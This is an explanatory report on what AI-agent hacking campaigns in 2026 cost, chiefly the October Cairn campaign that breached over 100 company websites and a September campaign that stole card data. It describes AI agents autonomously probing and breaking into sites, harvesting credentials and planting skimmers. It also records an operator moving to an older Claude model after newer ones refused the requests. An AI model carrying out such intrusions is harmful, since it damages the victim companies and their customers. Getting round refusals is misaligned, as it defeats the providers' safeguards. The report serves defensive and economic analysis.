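# What it cost to breach over 100 company websites with AI agents in the October 2026 campaign

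## The campaign and who made the estimate

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, estimated that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used roughly $5,000 worth of AI to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, or about $50 per break-in. Satter (2026) reported the estimate for Reuters on 19 October in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Two days later, Forlini (2026) quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, in the *Fortune* article *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. Chandrasekaran cited the $50 figure as a sign that AI agents change the economics of breaking into computers.

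The $5,000 covers only the use of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models take in and produce text, and their providers charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and some tools, such as the means to open web pages and run programs, and acts over many steps without anyone dictating each one. A harness is the software that runs these agents, stores what they find and assigns their next task. The operator, in this case the hacker, sets the targets and goals. An attack project is one job in the harness, usually one target with one goal. A breach is any access to a company's system that its owner did not permit, whether or not the intruder took anything.

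### Three weeks of attacks

The operator started on 25 September 2026 and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By about 16 October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, or nearly sixty a day. According to Satter, the operator outlined the preferred tactics for them in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or a few dozen words in English.

Satter also writes that the hacker did almost none of the work, which seems fair as a description of the break-ins, but some work came before the agents started. Fagerland translates a typical task from the Chinese in his own report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), which NorForge published on 19 October under his first name alone. According to the task, the sites on the agents' list were real shops in the four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and a program had already checked that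 each would accept an order. The flow of tasks also appeared to be heavily automated. So somebody had built or acquired a system that picked out shops of a certain size, tested them and fed them to the agents. As far as Fagerland could tell, the operator wanted to gain lasting access to shops and their payment systems and make money from it later.

A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. A hundred of them would take about 96 days if run one after another, but the campaign was only three weeks old. The harness must therefore have run four or five intrusions at once on average, even without counting the time spent on failures. There were more than a thousand failures, so the true number was probably a good deal higher.

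Most of those hours were spent looking for weaknesses and testing them. In one case that impressed Fagerland, the agents found nothing wrong with a big company's public application. They then searched digital records for other machines connected with the company, found an internet-facing control panel, and spotted a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported using the flaw to make the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly thirty years, did not consider this beginner's work. He chose this single case because it was striking, so it is better evidence of what the agents could do than of what they usually did. It did change his mind about whether agents used for hacking would need at least some supervision, as he had assumed.

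The agents appeared to run on both Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are commercial products available to ordinary customers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave Forlini two reasons why such products have become useful to attackers over the past year or so. The models have become much better at programming, which also helps them read through large amounts of code, a good part of security work. They have also become better at operating other software, whereas earlier models mostly wrote text for a person to act on.

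### Open control panels

Fagerland found the campaign because the operator had left its control panels open on the internet. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security had reported on a different campaign against online shops and named the harnesses its operator used. One was Cairn, an open-source program that moves step by step from a starting point towards a goal and keeps a shared record of what its agents discover. An operator follows the work through a control panel, a web page that should be protected by a password. Fagerland followed this lead by searching commercial services that index internet-connected machines, and found Cairn panels with no password.

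He began finding the panels around 2 October, a week into the campaign. He found only a handful at first, but new ones kept coming online. Some were empty, and others had legitimate users, including professional testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. After setting those aside, he had more than 20 panels that looked malicious, and he could use them to follow the attacks as they happened.

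Fagerland grouped the unnamed panels by the language of the instructions, the choice of targets and the wording of the tasks, and 14 of them seemed to belong together. *Inside Cairn* labels this cluster AIA0001 and counts more than 1,100 attack projects in it. Satter's count of more than 1,200 attempted sites is a little higher, perhaps only because the counts date from different days.

The sources differ on whether one person ran the campaign. Satter consistently refers to a single hacker, while Fagerland's report uses both "actor" and "group". Similarities among the 14 panels suggest a common operation, which one person or several could have run. If several people shared the work, the $50 calculation would not change, but the case would be weaker evidence for the conclusion, drawn by Fagerland and others, that AI agents greatly increase what a lone attacker can do.

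The other panels belonged to other attackers. One stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. All appeared to be after money, and Fagerland saw no obvious sign of a government behind any of the panels. He is cautious about drawing conclusions from that, since a government's hackers would presumably know how to secure a dashboard.

The same caution applies to the price, because the estimate comes from an operator careless enough to leave the panels open. A more careful attacker might waste fewer tokens on hopeless targets, or spend more on each target to stay hidden. These panels don't show which is more common.

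Cairn's author, who goes by "le1xia0" online, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The author had written on X that the program was not designed for hacking attacks and that any such use was unintended. This is compatible with Fagerland's description of Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that happens to suit penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses.

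### What the companies said

Reuters independently reviewed the operator's activity in Cairn and identified the victims, which Fagerland's report does not name. They include the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

Deere told Reuters it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed." SharkNinja said it had contained the threat and that the hack had hit a standalone site that held only product support information. Cummins said only that it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor runs for it. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged breaches. The other companies in the records did not return Reuters' messages.

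These replies come from companies with an interest in making the damage sound small, but they are specific enough to help clarify what the $50 estimate covers. SharkNinja says the attackers reached a side site, and Cummins says another firm operated the site. The $50 is the estimated price of getting into a company's website, which may not give access to its internal network or customer records.

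Of the more than one hundred companies, five gave Reuters a response it could print, and one of those had not yet confirmed any incident. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), a news summary of the NorForge report, says that the researchers checked some of the breaches directly and found access tools on the attacked sites. For most of the sites, though, the public evidence consists of the agents' own records.

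Reuters could not establish how much data the operator took. If Fagerland is right that the plan was to gain access first and profit from it later, knowing the amount in October would not have shown how much harm the campaign did.

The open panels also put the victims at further risk, because anyone who found one could read what the agents had collected, including passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to one another. Radar Digital reports that there were hundreds of these secrets and that an automated check classed 11% of them as valid. Because of this risk, NorForge kept the panels' addresses private. It worked with Reuters to warn the affected companies and tried to have the panels taken offline, which depended on the firms hosting them. Some panels stayed reachable during the investigation.

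### Whose figure it is

Fagerland made the estimate of $50 per breach. Satter attributes both that figure and the $5,000 total to him by name. Later coverage follows the Reuters story. Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* on the Swedish business site Realtid, credits the findings to Fagerland and describes NorForge as Norwegian-led. Forlini attributes the cost to unnamed "researchers" who spoke to Reuters.

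A second estimate is easy to mistake for this one. Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at Gambit Security, estimated that a campaign Gambit had uncovered cost about $25 per target. Sela (2026) published that figure in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* on 22 September, three days before the October campaign began, so it cannot refer to the same attacks. Both campaigns targeted online shops and used Cairn, and both figures are a few tens of dollars. But the campaign Gambit uncovered went back to July and cost more in total. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* puts its total cost at $12,000 to $18,000, compared with Fagerland's $5,000 for the October campaign.

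The two figures also don't show that the price of a breach doubled in a month, because Sela's is per target and Fagerland's is per successful breach. Those quantities differ greatly when most attacks fail, as about nine in ten did in the October campaign.

*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a third case, which appeared in November. Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at 10. A shared language and a shared, freely available harness are weak grounds for treating this operation and the October campaign as one. The success rate was also far higher than in October, at about half of the known targets. These ten organisations do not belong in the October total.

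Fagerland's figure of about $50 per breach is an estimate, not a billed amount. He could read on the open panels what the agents had tried and found, but he could not see how many tokens they had used. According to Radar Digital's summary, NorForge put the average cost of an attack project at about $5, including projects that failed or stopped early, and the success rate at about 10%. At that rate, each breach took about ten projects, or $50. NorForge described the uncertainty as considerable.

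## How an AI agent's work becomes a bill

An attack project can run for a day or longer but costs only $5 on average. Each time an agent sends text to a language model, it adds a separate charge to the bill, which on a cheap model is usually a fraction of a cent. The total depends most on which model the agents use, but also on how many calls they make and how much text they send in each.

### From a goal to model calls

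Cairn's agents get from a project's starting point to its goal in a cycle of facts and intents. In the NorForge report, Snorre Fagerland defines a fact as something an agent has found out and an intent as the step it will take next. Agents post their facts on a shared record called the blackboard, where the operator can also add hints. An agent takes up an intent, carries it out and posts the result, and the cycle starts again. In *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) likewise describes agents repeatedly returning to the record to plan their next move.

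The operator pays for all of these steps, including the many that lead to dead ends. The NorForge report shows one project, an attack on a major American online retailer, as a branching graph in which some paths stop short and one reaches the goal.

The harness, Cairn, adds nothing to the token bill itself. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the developer slabb (2026) ran Cairn with its attack mode off, a dummy in place of a real agent, and no account at any AI provider. The log shows that Cairn's scheduler assigned the dummy an intent and recorded three seconds later that the dummy had finished.

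With a real model, one intent can take many calls. The agent's software sends the model its instructions, the facts so far and a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs some reasoning and a tool call, for example to open a web page. The software runs the tool, adds the result and sends everything back, because the model retains nothing from the previous call. Running a tool on the operator's own machine uses no tokens, but the model uses tokens when it reads the result.

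### Why long projects cost more

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* states the billing rule as the number of tokens times the price. Input and output have different prices, so the formula for a whole project is:

cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input is everything the model reads. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing* counts instructions, tool results, retrieved documents and earlier conversation as input. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning that the customer never sees. According to Puter's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026), DeepSeek's models reason before they answer unless the customer turns this off. DeepSeek charges for this reasoning at the output rate, which is four times the input rate for its cheaper model.

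Even so, most of an agent's tokens are input, because it resends the earlier text with every call. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and background. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the hundredth 208,000. The hundred calls send 10.9 million tokens in total, about fifty times the length of the finished record.

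In general, if the starting text has s tokens and each step adds a tokens, n calls send n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In the same example, 200 calls send 41.8 million tokens, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input.

Providers soften this with a discount for repeated text. If a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse work it has already done, a practice known as caching. DeepSeek's cheaper model, V4.1 Flash, costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input at off-peak times, but only $0.003 per million for repeated input, which is 98% less. (Prices double on weekdays during Chinese office hours. By Puter's count, that covers 35 of the week's 168 hours, so an operator whose agents run day and night mostly pays the lower rate.)

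In the hundred-step example, all but about 200,000 of the 10.9 million input tokens are repeats. The discount cuts the session's cost on V4.1 Flash from $1.67 to about 9 cents, of which 3 cents is for output at $0.60 per million tokens.

That is the best case, since DeepSeek does not guarantee the discount and the match must be unbroken from the first token. A record that only grows at the end preserves the match, but a change near the top makes everything after it count as new text.

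Cairn's design probably lowers some costs and raises others. An agent that starts on a new intent can work from the posted facts, which should be much shorter than everything earlier agents read to find them. But its text may match recent requests only in the opening instructions, so more of it costs the full price.

### What $5 buys

The panels contained clues about which models the operator used. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) reports two of the agent names that NorForge found. One combines "claudecode" with "deepseek-v4.1-flash", and the other "openrouter" with "deepseek". OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to AI providers. Fadda notes that Fagerland treated the names as clues, since they do not prove which model did the work.

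The first name also suggests a different reading of Satter's statement that the campaign seemed to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a program that people can connect to other companies' models. DeepSeek offers access in Anthropic's format, and until 1 November it waived its fees for web searches that its servers ran for Claude Code users. So the agents may have used Anthropic's software with DeepSeek's model, in which case the money for those tokens went to DeepSeek. Antipov (2026) reads the evidence this way in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*.

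Nobody outside the operation knows the actual mix of models, so any conversion of $5 into tokens is only an illustration. For a Claude model, Puter offers a comparison: at peak rates, V4.1 Flash costs 17 to 25 times less per token than Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8 fit that range. Sacra's *DeepSeek pricing incentivizes prompt reuse* puts Anthropic's charge for repeated text at a tenth of the normal input price, which would be $0.50 per million. On these assumptions, $5 buys one of the following:

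| What the $5 pays for | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Claude Opus 4.8, assumed prices |
|---|---|---|
| New input only | 33 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Repeated input only | 1.7 billion tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Output only | 8.3 million tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Hundred-step sessions as in the example | about 54 | less than one |

On Opus 4.8, $5 would run out at about the 77th step of the first session. The 54 sessions that $5 buys on V4.1 Flash would cost about $410 on Opus 4.8, roughly eighty times as much. The gap is much wider than Puter's, partly because of the off-peak rate and partly because repeated text, which makes up most of an agent's input, is about 170 times cheaper on V4.1 Flash. At Puter's ratio, $5 of DeepSeek usage would become $85 to $125. Across both estimates, a thousand such projects would cost between $85,000 and $410,000. These figures assume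 the same number of tokens on each model, though a stronger model might finish the same job in fewer steps.

In the illustration, $5 buys 54 sessions on DeepSeek, or about 5,400 calls, but only 77 calls on Opus 4.8. Over the 23 hours of a typical successful project, the DeepSeek figure works out to one call every 15 seconds, which is believable for agents that work without a break. The Opus figure works out to one every 18 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a day of constant probing. By this rough check, a $5 project looks much more like DeepSeek than Opus 4.8. This is weak support for the $5 itself, because Fagerland may have assumed a cheap model to reach it.

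### Where the $5,000 comes from

The total is not based on logged usage because Fagerland could not see the agents' token use. According to Antipov, the researchers also found no bills. In the September campaign, investigators did recover an account balance.

The $5,000 appears to come from multiplying a typical project cost of $5 by a thousand projects. Using the 1,100 projects in Fagerland's report would give $5,500, and using Satter's 1,200 attempted sites would give $6,000. These differences don't matter for an estimate this rough.

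The $5 figure is the uncertain part. Neither Radar Digital nor Antipov explains how NorForge arrived at it, so readers of their accounts cannot check it. The panels did show how many steps a project took and what the agents posted, and the agents' names suggested a model with a public price. Someone with that information could guess the number of tokens per step and calculate the cost. The result could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, because the blackboard holds only what the agents posted and none of the text they read.

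The choice of model could produce a larger error. If one in twenty projects had used Opus 4.8 at $410 each and the rest had used DeepSeek at $5 each, the average would be about $25 per project and the campaign's total about $25,000. An outsider could easily miss such a small share of expensive usage, and the published total would then be far too low.

Spending also varied widely between projects. Antipov reports that some tasks ran for more than five days. Those must have cost several times as much as a project that the agents gave up on after an hour or two, and perhaps far more if their records kept growing. The typical project may well have cost less than $5, with a minority of long ones raising the average.

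### What changes the price

DeepSeek's prices for new text have hardly moved since early 2025. An older edition of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, from the time of its V3 model, has nearly the same off-peak rates for new input and output as the list for V4.1 Flash. In between, DeepSeek sold V4 Flash for much less, then raised its price when it introduced separate peak rates in August 2026. The great change is in the price of repeated text:

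| DeepSeek model and period | New input | Repeated input | Output | Hundred-step session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, early 2025, off-peak | $0.135 | $0.035 | $0.55 | 43 cents |
| V4 Flash, before mid-August 2026 | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 7 cents |
| V4 Flash, from mid-August 2026, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | 15 cents |
| V4.1 Flash, October 2026, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 9 cents |

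The first three columns of figures are prices per million tokens. Between the first row and the last, the cost for an agent falls by nearly four-fifths, though an ordinary chatbot user, who sends short and varied messages, would barely notice the difference. The 43 cents for V3 is partly theoretical, because that model could take in only 64,000 tokens at once and the session would have hit that limit before its thirtieth step. V4.1 Flash can take in a million tokens at once.

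The models have also improved. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands, while V4 Pro scored 87.9. The hundred-step session costs about 47 cents on V4 Pro, so an operator who switched to V4.1 Flash could get slightly better results on this kind of work for a fifth of the price.

V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, so other companies can run them and compete with DeepSeek on price. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists V4 Flash at $0.09 per million tokens of new input and $0.18 for output, less than DeepSeek has charged for either. But Doubleword charges $0.02 for repeated input, so the hundred-step session costs 24 cents, more than at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Doubleword's cheapest option costs about half as much, but an answer may take up to 24 hours, too long for an agent that needs each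 answer before it can take the next step.

An operator can also run an open-weight model themselves and pay for machines instead of tokens. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 276 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Buying that hardware would probably not save money on a three-week campaign with a token bill of around $5,000. An operator might still do it for privacy, since no provider would see the requests.

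Many customers also pay less than the list price. OpenRouter notes that caching and discounts often make the real price much lower than the posted one, and DeepSeek gives new accounts some free credit. An operator who uses a stolen account pays nothing, because the bill goes to the account's owner. Illegally resold access may also cost less than the list price. Fagerland's $5,000 is best read as the value of the tokens the agents used, and the operator may have paid less.

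Safeguards can raise the cost. Commercial providers train their models to refuse requests for criminal hacking, and they close accounts they catch breaking the rules. Under pricing like DeepSeek's, which charges for all input and output text, a refusal still costs money. If one call in five ended in a refusal and the agent had to try again, it would need 25% more calls for the same progress. A banned operator can also lose prepaid credit and time spent setting up again elsewhere. Neither Radar Digital nor Antipov mentions refusals or bans in the October campaign, so their effect on its cost is unknown.

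A ban from an expensive provider might reduce the operator's bill by pushing the work to cheaper models. About one project in ten succeeded in October, at an estimated $50 per breach. An expensive model, at $85 to $410 per project, would have cost more per breach even if it never failed, unless it also needed far fewer tokens. An operator attacking online shops in bulk therefore had good reason to choose the cheap model, and would lose little if Anthropic closed the account. Someone who needed the strongest model available to get into one well-defended company would lose more.

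## From the cost of an attempt to the cost of a breach

An attacker who pays for many attempts and succeeds in only a few has to charge the whole bill to those few. Let S be the AI spending, N the number of targets attacked and B the number breached. The cost per attempt is S/N and the success rate is B/N. Dividing one by the other cancels N and leaves S/B, so:

cost per breach = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

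In the October campaign, $5,000 spread over 1,200 sites is about $4.17 per attempt. A hundred of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, which is one in twelve, or about 8.3%. Dividing the cost per attempt by that success rate gives $50 per breach. This matches NorForge's calculation but doesn't independently confirm it, because the $5,000 seems to come from the estimate of $5 per project.

The $50 is an average over a long campaign. An attacker with only $50 could make twelve attempts, and the chance that all twelve fail is (11/12)^12, or about 35%. A 95% chance of at least one breach takes 35 attempts and about $146. These figures assume that every site is equally hard to breach and that the attempts are independent. The October operator had 1,200 sites on the list, so there was little risk of breaching none.

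### What the $50 pays for

If every attempt cost the same, about $46 of the $50 would pay for eleven failed attempts and $4 for the one that succeeded. Successful attempts probably cost more than $4, since they took about 23 hours on average and, according to Radar Digital, some of the other projects were interrupted.

If a success costs $15, the eleven failures cost the other $35, or $3.18 each, which is still most of the $50. Failures would account for less than half only if a success cost more than $25 and the average failure less than $2.27, a ratio of more than eleven to one. That could happen if the agents gave up on most sites within a couple of hours. So failures probably account for most of the $50, but the published figures don't prove it.

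A successful 23-hour attack costs 18 cents an hour to run if its total cost is $4.17, or 65 cents an hour if it is $15. Dividing $50 by 23 hours gives $2.17 an hour, which is too high because the $50 pays for twelve attempts and the 23 hours cover only one. Calculating the average hourly cost for the whole campaign would also require the hours spent on failed attempts.

### Sites, projects and companies

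The published counts use three different units. Snorre Fagerland reported 1,100 attack projects and Satter reported 1,200 websites, while the hundred victims are companies. One company can own several websites, and an operator can start several projects against the same company.

Counting attempts by company instead of by website doesn't change the cost per breached company, because the number of attempts cancels out. If the 1,200 sites belonged to 1,000 companies, the cost per attempt would rise to $5 and the success rate to 10%, so the cost per breached company would still be $50. The cost per breached website could be lower. It would be about $38 if the agents got into 130 sites belonging to those 100 companies.

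The cancellation works only if the total spending is known. Depending on which count of projects is right, the total could be $5,500 or $6,000 instead of $5,000, which would make the cost per breached company $55 or $60.

The success rate is more sensitive to the choice of unit, as in the separate Cairn case from November. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the case in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). According to Zorz, the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got into 10. The success rate was therefore at most 53% by organisation, but 40% by operation if each breach took one successful operation. Some of the difference comes from retries, since a failed operation still counts when a second one against the same organisation succeeds. EconoTimes' *Unit 42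 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, so the rate per operation is uncertain.

Unfinished projects could also distort the figure. The October campaign was still running when Satter's count ended, and at nearly sixty new sites a day, dozens of projects were probably still open. If 100 of the 1,200 had not finished and later succeeded at the same rate as the rest, they would add about nine breaches and a little more spending, and the $50 would fall by only a few dollars.

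The cost per breach should include projects that the operator stopped early, because the operator paid for them. But counting them in the success rate makes the agents look less capable than they were. If the operator had stopped 400 of the 1,200 projects early, the agents would have succeeded in 100 of the 800 they were allowed to finish, or 12.5%, and the cost per breach would still be $50.

### How reliable the breach count is

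A Cairn operation ends when the model decides that it has met the goal, when it runs out of options or when the operator stops it. The model therefore judges its own work, and it can mistake an ambiguous server reply for a success. Satter is careful to write that, in the case that most impressed Fagerland, the agents "reported" making the server run their commands.

There is some outside evidence, namely NorForge's direct checks of some sites and the acknowledgements by Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses. Reuters identified the other victims from the Cairn records, which is not the same as confirming that the attacks on them worked. (In the September campaign, Gambit Security had one of the attacker's own servers to examine.)

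Four acknowledged incidents out of more than a hundred are little evidence for estimating the cost of a breach. Dividing $5,000 by four gives $1,250 per breach, but this is a poor estimate because it counts every company that didn't answer as not breached.

The replies are slight evidence that the records are accurate. Of the five companies that replied, four acknowledged a breach, and Cummins had not yet confirmed or denied one. If half the recorded successes were false, and companies were equally likely to reply either way, the chance of getting four acknowledgements and no denials would be one in 16. If three-quarters were false, it would be one in 256. A company that had found nothing wrong may have been less likely to answer a reporter, so these odds overstate the strength of the evidence. Still, they make it hard to believe that most of the hundred recorded breaches didn't happen.

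However, an automated check classed only 11% of the passwords and keys on the panels as valid, which suggests that much of what the agents logged was of no immediate use. The figure is not an error rate for breaches, because passwords expire and such a tool may be unable to test every kind of key.

The count could also be too low. "More than 100" is a minimum, and the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems. If an agent got into a server but no further, the project may have counted as a failure even though the server was breached. According to Radar Digital's summary, NorForge also cautioned that different groups had different criteria for a completed operation. An operator who counts any foothold as a success will record a higher success rate than one who counts only access to the payment system, even if their agents do equally well.

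Some of the access was probably worth very little. Access to SharkNinja's product support site, for example, is worth much less than access to a payment system. Agents can move from the site they were given to a company's other machines, so a project aimed at a shop can end with access to a much less valuable machine.

Unit 42's case has the same problem. At a US teachers' union, the harness logged access to more than a million member records, while a site tied to a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, yet each counts as one breach. If only a quarter of the October breaches gave the operator something usable, each usable breach cost $200. That is the figure to compare with the break-even value, the least a breached target must earn for the attack to pay for itself.

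### How far the figure could move

The table shows the cost per breach for different numbers of real breaches, with AI spending at half, equal to, and double the estimate.

| Real breaches | Success rate over 1,200 sites | Spending of $2,500 | Spending of $5,000 | Spending of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1% | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| 50 | 4.2% | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| 100 | 8.3% | $25 | $50 | $100 |
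| 150 | 12.5% | $17 | $33 | $67 |

The cost per breach would be as low as $17 or as high as $400 only if both inputs were wrong in ways that push it in the same direction. If each input is probably right to within a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the cost per breach is probably right to within a factor of about 2.7, which gives a range of roughly $19 to $133.

Chance matters much less. If someone repeated the campaign many times against similar sites, the success rate would fall between 6.8% and 9.9% about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a cost per breach of $42 to $62.

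The true cost per breach seems more likely to be well above $50 than well below it. At the estimated spending, a cost of $10 would require 500 breaches, and there is no sign of that many in the published accounts. If a small share of projects used an expensive model and total spending was $25,000, as in the mixed-model example, the cost could be as high as $250. False successes would raise it further.

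### What better defence does to the price

Halving the success rate doubles the cost per breach. If online shops improved their security enough to cut the rate from 8.3% to 4.2%, a breach would cost $100, and $5,000 would pay for 50 breaches instead of 100. At 1%, a breach would cost about $417.

Halving the success rate exactly doubles the cost per breach only if the average attempt still costs the same. With successes at $15 and failures at $3.18, halving the rate raises the cost per breach to about $88, because cheap failures replace some of the expensive successes. Defences can also change how long a failure takes. Agents may abandon a site quickly if they find nothing to work on, which saves the attacker money. A site that has many leads but no way in costs the attacker more.

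Ordinary measures can probably lower the success rate a good deal. The attacks that Unit 42 studied exploited familiar flaws, such as weak passwords, faulty login checks and known bugs that nobody had fixed. Unit 42 concluded that AI agents had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets, but not the complexity of the methods. According to Zorz, Unit 42 believes that installing updates, managing accounts carefully and exposing fewer systems to the internet still work. The subtle flaw that impressed Fagerland suggests that these measures won't stop everything, though it is only one case.

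A company that fixes its website protects itself but does little to raise the attacker's average cost per breach. One fewer breach in the October campaign would have raised that average from $50 to $50.51. The average rises noticeably only when many companies on the list fix their websites.

Meanwhile, attempts are getting cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to Xint, models could not find the flaw in May, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and this is a single flaw in a browser, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the cost of attacking online shops is falling. But if the cost per attempt in a campaign like October's also fell tenfold, to 42 cents, defenders would have to cut the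 success rate from 8.3% to 0.83% to keep the cost of a breach at $50.

### Why a particular company may cost much more

The $50 is an average over shops that someone had already screened for business activity. The screening did not select for weak security, but the result still applies only to that kind of site.

Even within the list, the cost of a breach may have varied widely around the average. If 200 of the 1,200 sites were badly protected and the agents got into 45% of them, while the other 1,000 were well protected and the agents got into 1%, there would be 90 breaches in the first group and 10 in the second. The total would still be 100 and the average $50, but at $4.17 per attempt, a breach would cost about $9 in the first group and about $417 in the second. The real split is unknown, and many others would also fit the published totals.

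An operator who attacks in bulk can skip the difficult sites, but someone who wants to breach one particular company cannot. Twelve attempts at one site are also not equivalent to one attempt at each of twelve sites. If the first attempt failed because the site had no flaw, or had one that was too hard for the agents to find, another identical attempt will probably fail too.

The attacker then has to change something, which usually costs more. The attackers in Unit 42's case appear to have switched from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to the more expensive V4 Pro when they had trouble breaching a target. They could also let the agents run for longer, and operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. In one operation, against a semiconductor equipment supplier, the agents started with network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had already collected.

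Important targets aren't always well protected, though. The targets of Unit 42's attackers included chip companies, defence-policy bodies and human rights groups, yet the attackers had a much higher success rate than the October operator. Retries, preparation and added attack tools may explain part of the difference. At an assumed $5 per operation, the 25 operations would have cost $125, or $12.50 for each organisation breached.

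At the other extreme, IT Brew reports that an attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets with a mix of autonomous and manual methods. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, a rate of about 0.65%. If each attempt had cost $4.17, as in October, each confirmed breach would have cost about $640. Unit 42 may have missed some successes, and the manual work makes the comparison with October less exact. Even so, a breach in this campaign comes out about fifty times as expensive as one in the Cairn case, with almost the same assumed cost per attempt.

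## A September 2026 campaign whose spending records were recovered

Gambit Security recovered the operator's staging server, a machine that holds an attacker's tools, logs and stolen data, in the campaign it reported on 22 September 2026. The firm's findings include records of what the operator spent on AI. In every earlier case in this report, the cost of an attempt was an outsider's estimate or an assumption.

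### What Gambit could verify

Sela relies on three kinds of evidence. The server held stolen card data and the tools for stealing it. Gambit also checked victims' websites and found skimmers, which are scripts that copy customers' card details at checkout. Some skimmers were already gone, but web-scanning services had recorded them. The third kind of evidence is the agents' own logs and reports.

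Sela accepts that some of these reports may be inaccurate. Where Gambit could not check a claim, it looked for support in the attack logs, such as a reply from the victim's server. Sela argues for trusting the rest because many of the agents' claims proved accurate when Gambit checked them. That is reasonable, but the easiest claims to check involve a visible trace, such as a skimmer, and the agents may have been less reliable about the others. Sela calls the report interim, allows for a few errors and expects the campaign to be larger than described.

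### Three harnesses

The operator divided the work among three open-source harnesses. Strix searched websites for weaknesses. Cairn broke into them, sometimes starting from a Strix report. Hermes, an agent with a lasting memory, launched the jobs, steered them and did some of the hacking itself.

Each harness used different models, all through OpenRouter. Strix started on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later moved to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cairn ran on the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Hermes used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, after newer ones refused its requests.

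The operator typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes in 260 sessions, about seven or eight per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese to start an attack or try a particular next step. In one, the operator asked whether a vulnerability report contained anything worth pursuing. Sela describes the campaign as almost entirely unattended. That is fair for the long hours of probing, but the operator still helped decide which leads to follow, and the AI bill doesn't include the operator's time.

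Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* that the operator preferred shops that ran their own software, expecting them to be easier to breach. In one case the operator loaded 301 potential targets at once and told the agent to look only for serious flaws.

### The AI bill

A capture of the OpenRouter balance on 25 August shows $7,005.71 spent over four weeks, about $250 a day. The operator continued for three more weeks, during which the agents' logs record about twice as many model calls per day. Sela estimates from this that the total was $12,000 to $18,000. The recorded $7,005.71 is 39% to 58% of that total, and the rest is extrapolated.

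The range is plausible. If calls in the last three weeks cost as much as before, they would add about $10,500 and bring the total to $17,500, near the top of it. A total of $12,000 would mean the average call in those weeks cost about half as much as before, which could have happened if more of the work had moved to Cairn and its cheap model.

Both numbers might leave out other costs. Antipov says the balance is from one OpenRouter account, so any spending on other accounts would be extra. The campaign also needed servers, and InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) cautions that the published costs per company may not cover the attacker's infrastructure.

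The operator had also reviewed the costs and found a mean of $25.46 over 101 completed scans, with individual targets ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. This is direct evidence that AI spending can vary about 25-fold between targets in a single campaign, which could not be seen in the October panels.

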